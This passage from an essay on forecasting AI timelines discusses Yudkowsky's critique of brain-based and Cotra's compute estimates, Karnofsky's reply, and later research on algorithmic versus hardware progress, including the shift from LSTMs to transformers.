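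He also compares computation with energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. AI systems use energy differently from brains, and he sees no reason to think that they use computation the way brains do.

The comparison with energy goes too far. Enough computing to simulate every relevant process in a brain would be sufficient for someone who knew what to simulate, whereas twenty watts of electricity doesn't help anyone build a mind. A brain estimate therefore sets a kind of upper limit on the hardware needed to run a mind, provided researchers know what to simulate. But Yudkowsky is right that the estimate doesn't give a date, because it can't show when researchers will have that knowledge, and a better design could need much less hardware.

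He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. As he describes it, her calculation involves about 10^13 training steps on a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At the usual six operations per parameter per step, training would take about 2 × 10^28 operations. He predicted that if AI arrived by 2040, its makers would have found a method that needed less computation. He argued that an estimate based on today's methods is more likely to be too high than too low, because knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost.

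Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method was meant more to set bounds on the date than to pick one. That is a reasonable defence, and a weaker claim than Moravec's. GPT-4 used about a thousandth of the computing in Yudkowsky's version of Cotra's calculation. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction about the direction of the error, but only to the extent that GPT-4 can do what a human brain does, and in 2023 there was much that it could not do.

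### Hardware and algorithms

Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky pointed out that, at this rate, researchers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using methods from early 2017 and only about twice the computation. He did not believe this, because those methods did not include the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and almost every language model since.

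Later estimates of algorithmic progress are much faster than Cotra's assumption. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which halves the computing needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over much the same period. Measured in doublings, hardware and spending account for about 60% of the combined growth and algorithms for about 40%.

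In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and used published results for other innovations. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computing, from modest in small models to very large in big ones.

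This makes the division into 60% and 40% less meaningful than it looks. If the best algorithm is useful only on a large computer, some of the algorithmic progress depends on hardware, and a researcher with the computers of 2005 would have gained little from a description of the transformer. Moravec's pacing factor seems to have been real in that sense. The same invention can also save very different amounts of computing at different scales, which supports Yudkowsky's doubt that algorithms improve at one steady rate. A forecaster in 1998 who knew the speed of every future supercomputer would still have had to guess that someone would invent the transformer in 2017.
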